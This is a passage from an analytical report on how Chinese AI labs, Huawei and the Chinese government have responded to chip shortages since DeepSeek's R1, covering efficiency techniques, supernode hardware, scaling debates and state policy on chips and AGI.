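DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024 and published the design and the finished model. Other developers could therefore examine a working example before using scarce compute on their own experiments. Moonshot used latent attention in Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Z.ai used it in GLM-5 in February 2026. Azhar and Petrovic, whose report appeared in Huxiu, also list Ant Group's Ling-2.5 as a model that uses it. They say the method spread in about a year. That fits Moonshot, but Z.ai took 21 months.

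Several of the laboratories they visited accept a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. This makes a published result from another company's full-sized model especially valuable, because a small experiment may not show whether a gain will hold in a larger model.

Sparse attention spread faster than latent attention. DeepSeek released an experimental version in September 2025, and Z.ai's model report, *GLM-5*, listed the method five months later. One likely reason is that developers can add sparse attention to a finished model, as DeepSeek did, while latent attention is usually part of the design from the start. Muon also spread between companies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that use it.

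Laboratories also modify the methods they adopt. Kimi K3 uses a modified form of latent attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Moonshot's own Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text, as some of SpikingBrain's layers do. In V4, DeepSeek replaced latent attention with the layers that merge several tokens into one entry.

### Joining many weaker chips

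Huawei's engineers work on the same shortage through hardware. In a September 2024 speech, Xu Zhijun, then the company's rotating chairman, said that US sanctions were unlikely to end soon and that Chinese chipmaking would stay behind for a long time. He proposed to make up for this with a "super node + cluster" design, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun*.

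A supernode connects its chips with links fast enough that software can treat them almost as one machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical cables. SemiAnalysis estimated its speed at about 300 petaflops, compared with 180 for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. By that estimate, Huawei's system has about 1.7 times the computing power but uses more than five times as many chips.

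Large mixture-of-experts models suit such machines because these models constantly send tokens between chips. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that, for V4-Pro, this communication need not delay computation if a chip's links carry one gigabyte a second for every 6.1 trillion operations a second the chip performs. A slower chip therefore needs less bandwidth, so an Ascend 910C, at roughly 780 trillion operations a second, needs about 130 gigabytes a second, while a GB200 chip needs more than 400. DeepSeek tested its software for overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and reported that ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as without it. Moonshot recommends running K3 on supernodes of at least 64 processors.

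CloudMatrix's higher electricity use is a less serious drawback than its need for five times as many processors as the Nvidia system. SemiAnalysis put its power consumption at about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times that of the Nvidia system, and its energy use per operation at about 2.3 times as much. If both systems ran at 30% of their peak speed, a training run the size of V3's would use about 5.7 gigawatt-hours on CloudMatrix and 2.5 on Nvidia's machine. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would be around $260,000, or 5% of what DeepSeek gave as the rental cost of V3's main training.

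In May 2025 Huawei researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of the company's own Ascend chips at 30% of their theoretical speed. DeepSeek's H800s reached 35% to 39% by a similar calculation. Huawei's software thus used slightly less of each chip's capacity than DeepSeek's did, but this gap matters less than the weakness of Huawei's chips.

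Reliability is harder to judge from published figures. Xu said that Huawei's cloud had trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters for 40 days without interruption. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a job on 6,000 processors would stop almost three times a day. Xu's claim therefore probably means that software replaced failed parts and resumed the job automatically.

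Outside Huawei, training on Ascend chips has been harder. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on them but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia chips for training. It kept the Ascend chips for inference, where a failed processor interrupts some users' answers but does not stop a job running on thousands of chips.

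## How has the Chinese argument about compute changed since DeepSeek's R1?

R1 led many investors to ask whether AI needs so many chips. Developers of large models in China argued about this too, but most still wanted more compute. Between 2024 and 2026, they changed their minds mainly about their own efficiency and talent, and how far they were behind the Americans.

### Two opinions from 2024

In July 2024, six months before R1, Liang Wenfeng thought that Chinese laboratories used compute inefficiently. In an interview that ChinaTalk translated, he estimated that even the best of them might need twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. Together, they would need four times the compute for the same result.

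They also had fewer chips. Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money. The two handicaps multiply, so a lab that has a third of its competitor's chips and needs four times the compute for each result can produce only a twelfth as many results.

Liang wanted efficiency in order to scale further. DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models from limited resources, and he described this work as part of the research needed for scaling up. He also complained that Chinese companies treated the scaling law as they had treated Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, waiting at home for 18 months until others delivered something better. He thought China's lag of one or two years mattered less than its habit of imitating instead of inventing.

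Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, was more defiant at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud*, he told the audience to develop AI on the assumption that China's computing power is limited, and to drop the idea that China cannot lead without the most advanced chips. He proposed moving work from phones and other devices to data centres to take advantage of China's fast networks and plentiful electricity. For example, a Huawei phone takes at least six pictures each time the user presses the shutter, and could send them all to the cloud for processing.

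This lets a phone use a weaker chip, but the data centre then needs more chips. Zhang's answer was Huawei's CloudMatrix design, which pools the processors and storage of a whole data centre. He said it had trained trillion-parameter models for 40 days without interruption. Two months later his colleague Xu Zhijun claimed the same 40 days for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so one of them may have misstated the size.

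Zhang and Liang contradict each other less than it seems. Zhang, who had cloud services to sell, mostly took leading in AI to mean using it in thousands of Chinese industries, which a country could do with models somewhat behind the best. Liang wanted to build AGI, which requires the best models.

### The closed-door meeting of 26 January 2025

Days after R1's release, Li Guangmi, who runs the investment firm Shixiang, gathered dozens of AI researchers, investors and other practitioners to discuss DeepSeek. ChinaTalk translated the published summary, which lists the points made without naming the speakers. The summary therefore shows the range of opinion but not how many people held each view.

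The participants expected everyone to work on efficiency in the short term, but they thought long-term demand for compute would stay strong because "no company has enough". Someone suggested that DeepSeek might do even better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips, and someone else suggested that Americans used their chips too extravagantly. According to the summary, low-cost methods are compatible with buying more hardware or training larger models, but restrictions made these methods the main option in China.

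Much of the discussion was about the difference between leading and following. The participants compared AI progress to a staircase on which a follower needs about a tenth of the leader's compute for each step, because the leader has to train many models to find out what works, while the follower already knows the goal is reachable. Some defended OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion on data centres because trial and error at the frontier is expensive. The summary gives no calculation for the factor of ten, but if the estimate is even roughly right, R1's low cost is poor evidence that OpenAI could have developed the first such model cheaply.

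Exploring new methods still takes compute. According to the summary, an experiment on 10,000 chips might not teach a researcher much more than one on 1,000, but with only 100 chips each trial would take too long. The summary also warns that methods which save compute on a cluster of 2,000 chips (about the number DeepSeek used to train V3) may not work on one of 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more.

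Some participants were unimpressed by R1 itself. They thought its task had not been especially hard, and that reinforcement learning had only made the model choose more accurately among answers it could already produce. They compared the gain to that from running a model 32 times and taking the most common answer. Their view of reinforcement learning fits the evidence that training strengthened behaviors the base model already had, though a model that gets the answer right on the first attempt is much cheaper to use than one that needs 32.

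Participants at the meeting were confident about China's position. According to the summary, outsiders had thought China was two years behind, but DeepSeek showed that the gap was three to nine months.

### Amodei's case for the controls

Within days of R1's release, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier.

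His argument starts with the claim that when training becomes cheaper, companies still spend as much or more, because better models are so valuable. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A method that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million, or solve about six percentage points more of the tasks at any given budget. On these invented figures, a laboratory that keeps spending $10 million moves from 40% to 46% and one that keeps spending $100 million moves from 60% to 66%, so the gap between them stays the same.

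Amodei also argues that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, and he estimates that V3 trails the leading American models by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. He says only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was a little under a fifth of that, so DeepSeek saved less than the trend implies.

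This conclusion depends heavily on Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. His team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost about 30% as much as the American models, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend comfortably. Amodei is probably right that progress has sped up since 2020, but the size of DeepSeek's achievement is less certain than his calculation suggests.

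He considered R1 less impressive than V3. Companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, so spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. He guessed that DeepSeek had spent very little to turn V3 into R1, and the company later confirmed this, putting the cost at $294,000.

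Amodei thinks the controls matter because he expects AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips. He argues that smugglers can bring in tens of thousands, but hardly millions. If China cannot get millions, he expects the United States and its allies to lead for a time, and they may keep the lead because AI can help build better AI. He denies that R1 shows the controls failed, since DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, within a factor of two or three of what the big American laboratories had.

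That comparison counts weak and strong chips equally. The reported 50,000 chips included 30,000 H20s, and all 50,000 together had the computing power of about 25,000 H100s. If the American laboratories' chips were all as powerful as H100s, DeepSeek was behind by a factor of four to six. The participants in Li's meeting thought that even 50,000 chips was "definitely not reality". They thought DeepSeek had 10,000 old A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s.

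### A Chinese engineer's reply

Amodei's essay may have attracted more attention in China than in the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. Its author belongs to several WeChat groups of Chinese engineers, product managers and investors, and reports that many members thought Amodei was partly right but had left out important facts. One member wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." An unnamed engineer wrote a longer rebuttal that circulated widely.

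The engineer agrees with Amodei that DeepSeek's progress was predictable, and argues that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached this level in 2024 and 2025 by following known steps: cutting costs, training a larger model, then adding reinforcement learning. In the engineer's view, DeepSeek pushed existing tools to their limits without new mathematics or a new framework. This slightly understates the company's contribution, since it invented latent attention. The engineer also thinks DeepSeek could have trained R1-Zero without any data from OpenAI, which is plausible but untested.

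The two disagree about what the controls can achieve. The engineer concedes that they will delay some Chinese breakthroughs, but expects China to get around them eventually through investment, supply chains and its own chips. In the engineer's view, AI will spread as energy and cloud computing did, and no country will monopolise it.

This does not answer Amodei's main point, because he never claimed that the controls would keep China out for good. A lead of a few years would be enough for his argument if AI systems could improve themselves in that time faster than China catches up. If they cannot, the engineer is right that the controls only change the pace. R1 is no evidence either way, because it does not show how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

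### Three readings of R1

The optimistic reading of R1 was that compute matters less than people had believed. Some participants in Li's meeting leaned this way, saying that compute had held Chinese companies back until DeepSeek proved how much room there was for better methods, and that efficient models might not need especially powerful chips. Among well-known Chinese executives, Zhang Ping'an had come closest to this view before R1. Many others simply celebrated. Feng Ji, the founder of the video game studio Game Science, was talking about China rather than chips when he called DeepSeek an achievement that would shape the nation's destiny.

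A company can use compute better than its competitors and still not have enough, which is a problem for the optimistic reading. Chinese laboratories also did not act as if they believed that reading. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about three times as many operations as V3. If compute had stopped mattering, it could have settled for cheaper models of the same size.

Its behaviour fits the view that efficiency makes every chip worth more, so a laboratory should keep scaling and buy more chips. Liang is the clearest Chinese advocate of this view, which he already held in 2024. Amodei agrees about the economics but concludes that the United States should keep chips from China, while Liang concludes that DeepSeek should buy as many as it can at a reasonable price.

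More sceptical observers thought R1 showed little about the frontier because DeepSeek had followed a known path. The engineer who answered Amodei held this view, as did some participants in Li's meeting. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, gave a similar account a year later. He said that Chinese teams can carry out a new approach with very few chips once it has emerged, but that whether they can originate one is an open question.

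One can believe both that R1 followed a known path and that its methods make chips more valuable, as Amodei does. Only the belief that compute matters less is a reason to stop buying chips, and hardly anyone who had to train the next model acted on that belief.

### AGI-Next, January 2026

A year after R1, on 10 January 2026, several of these people met at AGI-Next, a public conference held in Beijing by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. Li Guangmi moderated the panel, which included Tang Jie of Zhipu, Lin Junyang of Alibaba and Yao. DeepSeek did not attend. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that the speakers wanted the industry to move from chatbots to agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. This shift would worsen the chip shortage, since agents use far more tokens than chatbots.

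Tang warned against reading too much into the success of China's open models. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said the gap with the United States might even be widening. The introduction to another translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, says only that the gap may not have narrowed. Tang's reason, as eWeek quotes it, was that American companies have many unreleased models, so public rankings compare China's best with only some of the American ones. The rankings do miss these models, but outsiders cannot measure them, and Chinese companies have unreleased models too.

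Tang planned to keep scaling but doubted that it would remain good value. He said that increasing the training data from 10 to 30 terabytes had helped and that 100 terabytes might help again, but that a company could spend one or two billion on such a step and get very little back. Reinforcement learning still brought gains, though smaller ones than before. He called plain scaling the "dumbest" way to improve a model and proposed judging methods by their "intelligence efficiency", the improvement they bring per unit of investment.

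The scaling law itself predicts diminishing returns of this kind, so they do not mean that it has failed. Halving the removable part of the error takes about a hundred times the compute, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase but removes only half as much error. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the smaller error lets the model do, which the law does not predict.

Tang was sure that a new paradigm would appear in 2026, perhaps through continual learning or better memory. He expected universities to contribute because their shortage of chips had eased. He said that a few years earlier companies had ten thousand chips and universities had one or none, but that the difference had since narrowed to perhaps tenfold.

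Lin worried mainly that serving customers left Alibaba too little compute for next-generation research, but he saw one possible advantage in the shortage. He said that rich laboratories waste chips on training runs that lead nowhere, while poor ones have to fit their algorithms and hardware together carefully. He hoped this might produce a model and a chip designed for each other.

Alibaba had already missed one such chance. In 2021 its chip designers asked Lin whether models would still be Transformers, the standard design for language models, in three years, the time it takes to develop a new chip. Lin replied that he did not even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Transformers were still standard in 2026, and Lin regretted not having pushed the idea harder.

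When Li asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20% and called that optimistic. eWeek attributes a figure below 20% to the speakers in general, but in both translations only Lin gives a number. Yao thought the chance was quite high, provided China had its own advanced chipmaking machines, business customers who pay for good models, and more researchers willing to take risks. He said that Chinese teams could reproduce a proven method within months, but that few people wanted to work on continual learning when nobody knew whether it could be done.

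Lin and Yao both thought scaling could still bring gains. Lin said developers had not yet put nearly enough compute into reinforcement learning. Yao saw no sign that growth in models' value to businesses would slow, as long as companies kept training larger models and adapting them to real tasks.

### Liang's meeting with investors, May 2026

The most detailed Chinese statement about scaling comes from a leaked text that DeepSeek has not confirmed. In late July 2026, a transcript of a long meeting between Liang and his investors, dated 20 May in the file, spread on the Chinese internet. Huxiu published it but warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text, that an AI system had edited it without marking who was speaking, and that names and numbers could be wrong. Huxiu had not heard the recording.

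The best evidence that the text is genuine comes from National Business Daily, where *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng talk about in a closed meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?") (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the meeting and called the content authentic. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) says that Bloomberg could not verify the content. But it also reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports of his remarks. That reaction fits a real leak better than an invention, but it does not show that the wording is accurate.

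The text contains mistakes. It mentions a "V3.2 Flash", which is probably V4-Flash. In the English version by The Low Down, an investor asks about catching up with the "MILES/office level". The translators take Miles to be DeepSeek's own training software, but the question makes more sense if the investor said "Mythos" and "Opus", two Anthropic models. The text is therefore more reliable for Liang's general opinions than for specific numbers or phrases.

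Liang told the investors that larger models always work better and can do new things, and that only a lack of compute had kept DeepSeek from training them. The company chose the size of its models by calculating what its chips could train, not by deciding how large a model needed to be. He said that when people in Silicon Valley say scaling has reached its limit, they are talking about Silicon Valley, and that China had never scaled far enough to find the limit. He did not see a limit for the Americans either.

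He also said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those for research, to train a model as large as the largest American ones, with about 800 billion active parameters. If a GB300 is about as fast at ordinary 16-bit arithmetic as the earlier GB200, these chips would equal about 125,000 H100s, or six times what DeepSeek reportedly owned. In three months they could train such a model on about 80 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. This suggests he had a much longer training run in mind than DeepSeek's own.

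Liang said DeepSeek's researchers work on efficiency because they want ordinary people to be able to afford its models, and because greater efficiency lets a laboratory train a larger model with the same amount of compute. He thought other companies had less reason to care, because a cheaper service brings in less money.

### Does the next breakthrough need chips?

Liang did not think compute would solve everything. He described progress towards AGI as a series of steps from language models to reasoning, then agents, then continual learning. He said current models can outperform people when given complete instructions and background, but cannot join a company and learn the job in two months as a new employee does. Once they can, he expects them to help develop their own successors.

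Liang said that nobody in the world had yet made continual learning work, although DeepSeek had many promising ideas. As far as he knew, then, the new paradigm had still not arrived four months after Tang's confident forecast. He told the investors that looking for it "doesn't burn cards", because it takes ideas and very few chips. He compared the search to a lucky dip, where anyone can reach in and nobody knows who will pull out the prize.

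This is hard to reconcile with what Lin said in January. If exploration needs few chips, American companies gain little from putting huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, and a Chinese laboratory is as likely as any to find the answer. DeepSeek's history suggests that both men are partly right. Latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, which required almost no resources, but a team then needed months to make it work. Participants in Li's 2025 meeting also thought a hundred chips would be too few for useful experiments. Chips probably matter less for coming up with ideas than for testing which of them work in a large model.

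Liang's own remarks support the same conclusion. He told the investors that all the differences between China and the United States, in talent, models and applications, were ultimately due to compute. He said Chinese researchers were less experienced because they could run fewer experiments, an explanation that would make little sense if experiments needed very few chips.

Data was another exception to the claim that compute explains everything. Liang said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which meant writing or checking examples for the later stages of training. American companies had started earlier, and he thought China needed about another year to deal with the problem, however much money or hardware it had.

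Liang's audience also matters, because he was speaking to people who were investing in DeepSeek. The company wanted to buy chips, and it would help if investors believed that chips were all it lacked. But he also told them their money would be hard to spend. If DeepSeek managed to buy 20 billion yuan's worth of chips that year (about $3 billion), he said, its purchasing department would have done extremely well. That remark appears in 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* ("Four hours, 118 answers"), a list of his statements that Tencent Technology compiled from the meeting.

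Outside analysts read the leaked DeepSeek transcript differently. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) concentrates on the chip shortage. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats the shortage more as a condition DeepSeek has to work under, and puts learning at the centre of Liang's plan. The transcript supports both readings, since Liang wanted chips in the short run to train larger models but was betting on a discovery in the long run.

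### What changed between 2024 and 2026?

Liang's opinion of scaling hardly changed. In both 2024 and 2026, he said he wanted efficient designs so that DeepSeek could scale up. Tang's position also stayed roughly the same. Before R1, he said that the scaling law still had a long way to go but would not guarantee AGI. After R1, at AGI-Next, he planned both to keep scaling and to look for something new.

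Liang changed his mind about how efficiently China uses its compute. In 2024 he thought Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same results. By 2026 he believed they had a lasting cost advantage, because American companies had never been forced to economise. He said DeepSeek was one to two years behind the United States with a twentieth of the compute, and he wanted to cut the gap to six months or even three.

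Using a twentieth of the Americans' compute is less impressive than it sounds, because latecomers need less compute. Frontier training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, so the Americans were using about an eighteenth as much two years earlier. DeepSeek was about as efficient as they had been if it was two years behind, and almost five times as efficient if it was one year behind. Liang's estimates of the delay ranged from six months to two years within the same meeting, so his figures don't establish how large the advantage was.

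Confidence in Chinese researchers also grew. In 2024 Liang thought that Chinese companies lacked the confidence to innovate and did not know how to organise talented people. In 2026 he saw almost no difference in talent apart from the experience that more chips would bring. In Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* (January 2026), the entrepreneur Wang Qian recalled that two or three years earlier people had constantly questioned whether China had enough talent for such work. Those doubts had largely disappeared, though the gap in computing power remained.

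Estimates of China's lag became more pessimistic over the same period. In January 2025 the participants in Li's meeting put it at three to nine months, and Amodei thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. A year later Tang feared that the gap was widening, and in May 2026 Liang spoke of a lag of one to two years. The estimates are rough and do not all compare the same things, but they suggest that model developers lost the optimism of early 2025.

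It is harder to say how much of this change R1 caused, because reasoning models and agents increased the demand for chips in the same years and the export controls changed several times. The speakers also had different audiences. A participant in a closed meeting can be franker than the founder of a newly listed company on stage. Liang spoke to a journalist in 2024 and to investors in 2026. Most of the speakers run or finance large-model companies, which need chips whatever the speakers believe about AGI. Zhu Songchun, who does not build such models, still rejected the scaling route in July 2026.

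## What have the Chinese government and armed forces concluded?

Since DeepSeek released R1, Chinese leaders have called for both more efficient models and more powerful Chinese chips, usually in the same documents. After months of resistance, they also let companies buy a limited number of Nvidia processors. This looks like a plan to gain time while China builds its own chips, but no official text describes such a plan. The leadership has also shown less interest in AGI than Liang Wenfeng has.

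### Official plans for chips and models

On 25 April 2025, three months after R1's release, the Politburo (the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party) held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi Jinping said that China had to face up to its shortcomings, master high-end chips and basic software, and build a hardware and software system under its own control. He also wanted the construction of computing infrastructure to be coordinated. The published account contains nothing about saving compute or about general AI, but state media summarise such meetings selectively.

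The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, gave more detail in the "AI Plus" plan it issued that August. Most of the plan concerns adoption, including a target of more than 90% for smart devices and AI agents by 2030. On models, the State Council promised to support several technical routes, new designs, and research into more efficient training and inference. It also called for breakthroughs in AI chips and ultra-large computing cluster technology. Officials would have had little reason to ask for such clusters if they expected efficient methods to replace chips.

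In March 2026 the national legislature adopted the *15th Five-Year Plan*, which covers 2026 to 2030. The government again promises research into efficient training and inference, but its language on chips is stronger. It intends to use "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and five other technologies. It promises only feasibility studies for ultra-large clusters. None of the plan's 20 headline targets measures chip output or computing power.

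The government does not explain what the unconventional measures are. In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer looks for clues in an article that the Central Party School's journal published alongside the plan. The article gives American and European chip laws as examples, with their large subsidies and local production requirements. But Schaefer found no explicit call for a huge new subsidy programme in that month's planning documents, and thinks the state has limited ability to speed up chip development. Until Chinese manufacturers catch up, laboratories have to rely on efficient methods and whatever foreign chips they can get.

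### How Beijing rationed Nvidia chips

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed the sales. In the summer of 2025 they pushed firms to avoid the H20, according to The Spokesman-Review. That September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told Alibaba and others to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). In January 2026 officials reportedly asked firms to halt orders for the much faster H200 too (Nusca, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, 2026).

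Six months later the government partly relented. Companies could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would get some, but the total for all companies might stay below 200,000. In *Game-changer?*, Feng (2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

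In August China approved the first deliveries of H200 chips, to ByteDance and Tencent. US licences apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

A quota of 200,000 H200s would provide ten times the computing power of DeepSeek's reported chip stock, and a little over a quarter as much as the Ascend 950PR chips Huawei planned to ship in 2026. It would help several laboratories train larger models and still leave Huawei plenty of customers.

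This is the best evidence that officials are trying to gain time. They could have kept blocking foreign chips if they thought efficient methods made them unnecessary, and they probably would not have held up purchases for half a year if their first priority had been training the best models. They may have had other motives. The Straits Times also mentions cybersecurity concerns, and refusing chips could be a bargaining tactic.

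State media present American pressure as another reason to switch to Chinese chips. In November 2026, after US officials began questioning Nvidia about its compliance with the export rules, the Global Times article *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) cited Chinese experts who thought the dispute could speed up the switch.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

How long China can wait for its own chips depends on what the government wants from AI. Models a year or two behind the best may be good enough for factories and hospitals, but not for a country that wants to reach AGI first. In early 2025 ChinaTalk published a debate on this question between two invented speakers, a Skeptic and a Believer who thinks China is racing to AGI.

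The Believer points out that the Politburo endorsed the development of general AI in the spring of 2023. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. Liang met Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks of R1's release. The state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, and Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan for computing infrastructure over three. The Believer thinks export controls are the only reason China has no clusters of 100,000 chips.

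The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term for general AI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as one model that does many ordinary tasks. The *People's Daily* explained it roughly that way after the 2023 meeting. When the industry ministry funded projects on general AI, it wanted data centres with just 1,024 processors, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The Bank of China's funding covers everything from chips to robots and new materials. The Skeptic also argues that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small sites, because no investor believed in AGI enough to gather them in one place.

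ChinaTalk thought the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy, but said it would change its mind if the state began to concentrate resources and changed its tone. The claim about investors now looks weak, because DeepSeek's backers gave the company more money in 2026 than Liang expected to be able to spend on chips that year.

Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that AGI is a top-priority project in the Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. Johnson mentions that the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed BIGAI, which shows that some officials take AGI seriously. But BIGAI pursues Zhu Songchun's small-data approach, so its funding is not evidence of a race to build larger models.

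The five-year plan fits the Skeptic's view better. General AI gets half a sentence, after a list of other technologies that includes AI agents and embodied AI. The English translation uses the phrase "actively exploring pathways" to general AI, but the Chinese original, reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has only the word for "explore". Schaefer suggests officials may doubt that scaling is the only route, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes from the short, careful wording that Beijing is still more interested in near-term applications.

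Trivium calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but CSET found general AI among the goals of the 2017 plan. Both can be right only if the 2017 plan meant general-purpose AI rather than AGI, in which case the new plan could mean the same. Under brain science, the new plan also commits the government to building a brain-inspired general intelligence system. The government therefore supports more than one route without saying which it prefers.

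The state's investment in DeepSeek was small too. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put 1 billion yuan into the company's first funding round, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Liang put in 20 billion. Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, report earlier speculation that the state's chip investment fund would lead the round, but Liang led it instead.

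One billion yuan would buy roughly 5,500 chips at the $27,000 per chip that SemiAnalysis's estimate implies, far fewer than the 50,000 GB300s Liang wanted for training. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, while the other outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages. The fund's holding gives the state a formal voice in the company but is too small to let it decide much.

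### Warnings about hype and waste

Some officials and prominent academics think the government already expects too much of AI. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that enthusiasts generalise from isolated successes and promise too much (quoted by Fu for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank). Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and still a long way from being real production tools.

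Others worry about wasteful building. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that if every province built its own AI industry, China would end up with overcapacity and bad debts. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, gave a similar warning about local tax breaks and investment. Even in Guangxi, a region of little importance in Chinese AI, the Party secretary had declared that the region could not be absent from the field. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric cars.

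China can be short of chips and still build too many computing centres, because chips scattered over many small centres are of little use to a laboratory that wants to train one very large model. Tan and Pan object to duplication, and their advice would suit a government that wanted to concentrate chips in a few big clusters. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, made a similar argument about models in 2023, when he called the repeated development of base models a tremendous waste. Baidu already had such a model, so Li stood to gain if others stopped building them.

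Mei and Sun doubt the abilities of current models, but in the remarks Fu quotes, neither discusses whether larger models would do better.

### What would a Chinese counterstrategy look like?

In the CSIS study, Harithas tries to work out how a Chinese planner would respond to the controls. This is an outsider's reconstruction, not an account of a known plan. Harithas expects China to reorganise its bureaucracy, concentrate its computing power, conceal its strengths and weaknesses, and look for ways around the technologies that Washington controls.

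The reorganisation is the best documented of these. In 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission and transferred much of the science ministry's work to other agencies. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, an engineer by training, leads both the commission and the group that directs semiconductor policy. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites Ding's statement that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI as evidence against a race.

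The evidence that China is concentrating its compute is weaker. Harithas cites a national computing network that was supposed to reach 300 exaflops by 2025, and calculates that five leading American AI companies had about 30 times as much. But the calculation counts each H100 at 4 petaflops, about four times its speed at the precision usual in training. If the Chinese target refers to that precision, the ratio is closer to seven. The network also shares out the capacity of many sites rather than concentrating it in one large cluster.

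Harithas suggests that China might hide large clusters at sites that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters. This is hard to test because anyone who believes it can take the absence of visible clusters as a sign that the hiding worked.

Possible ways around the controls include new methods of printing circuits, brain-like chips, training spread over several data centres, and algorithms that need less compute. The five-year plan supports some of these. In it, the government promises work on brain-inspired AI, chips stacked in three dimensions, and ways to combine memory with computation and electronics with light. Efficient algorithms are one approach among several in both Harithas's account and the official plans.

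### What military authors write about DeepSeek

Few public sources record military opinion on these questions. The main study, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), cites three 2025 papers by authors at People's Liberation Army (PLA) institutions.

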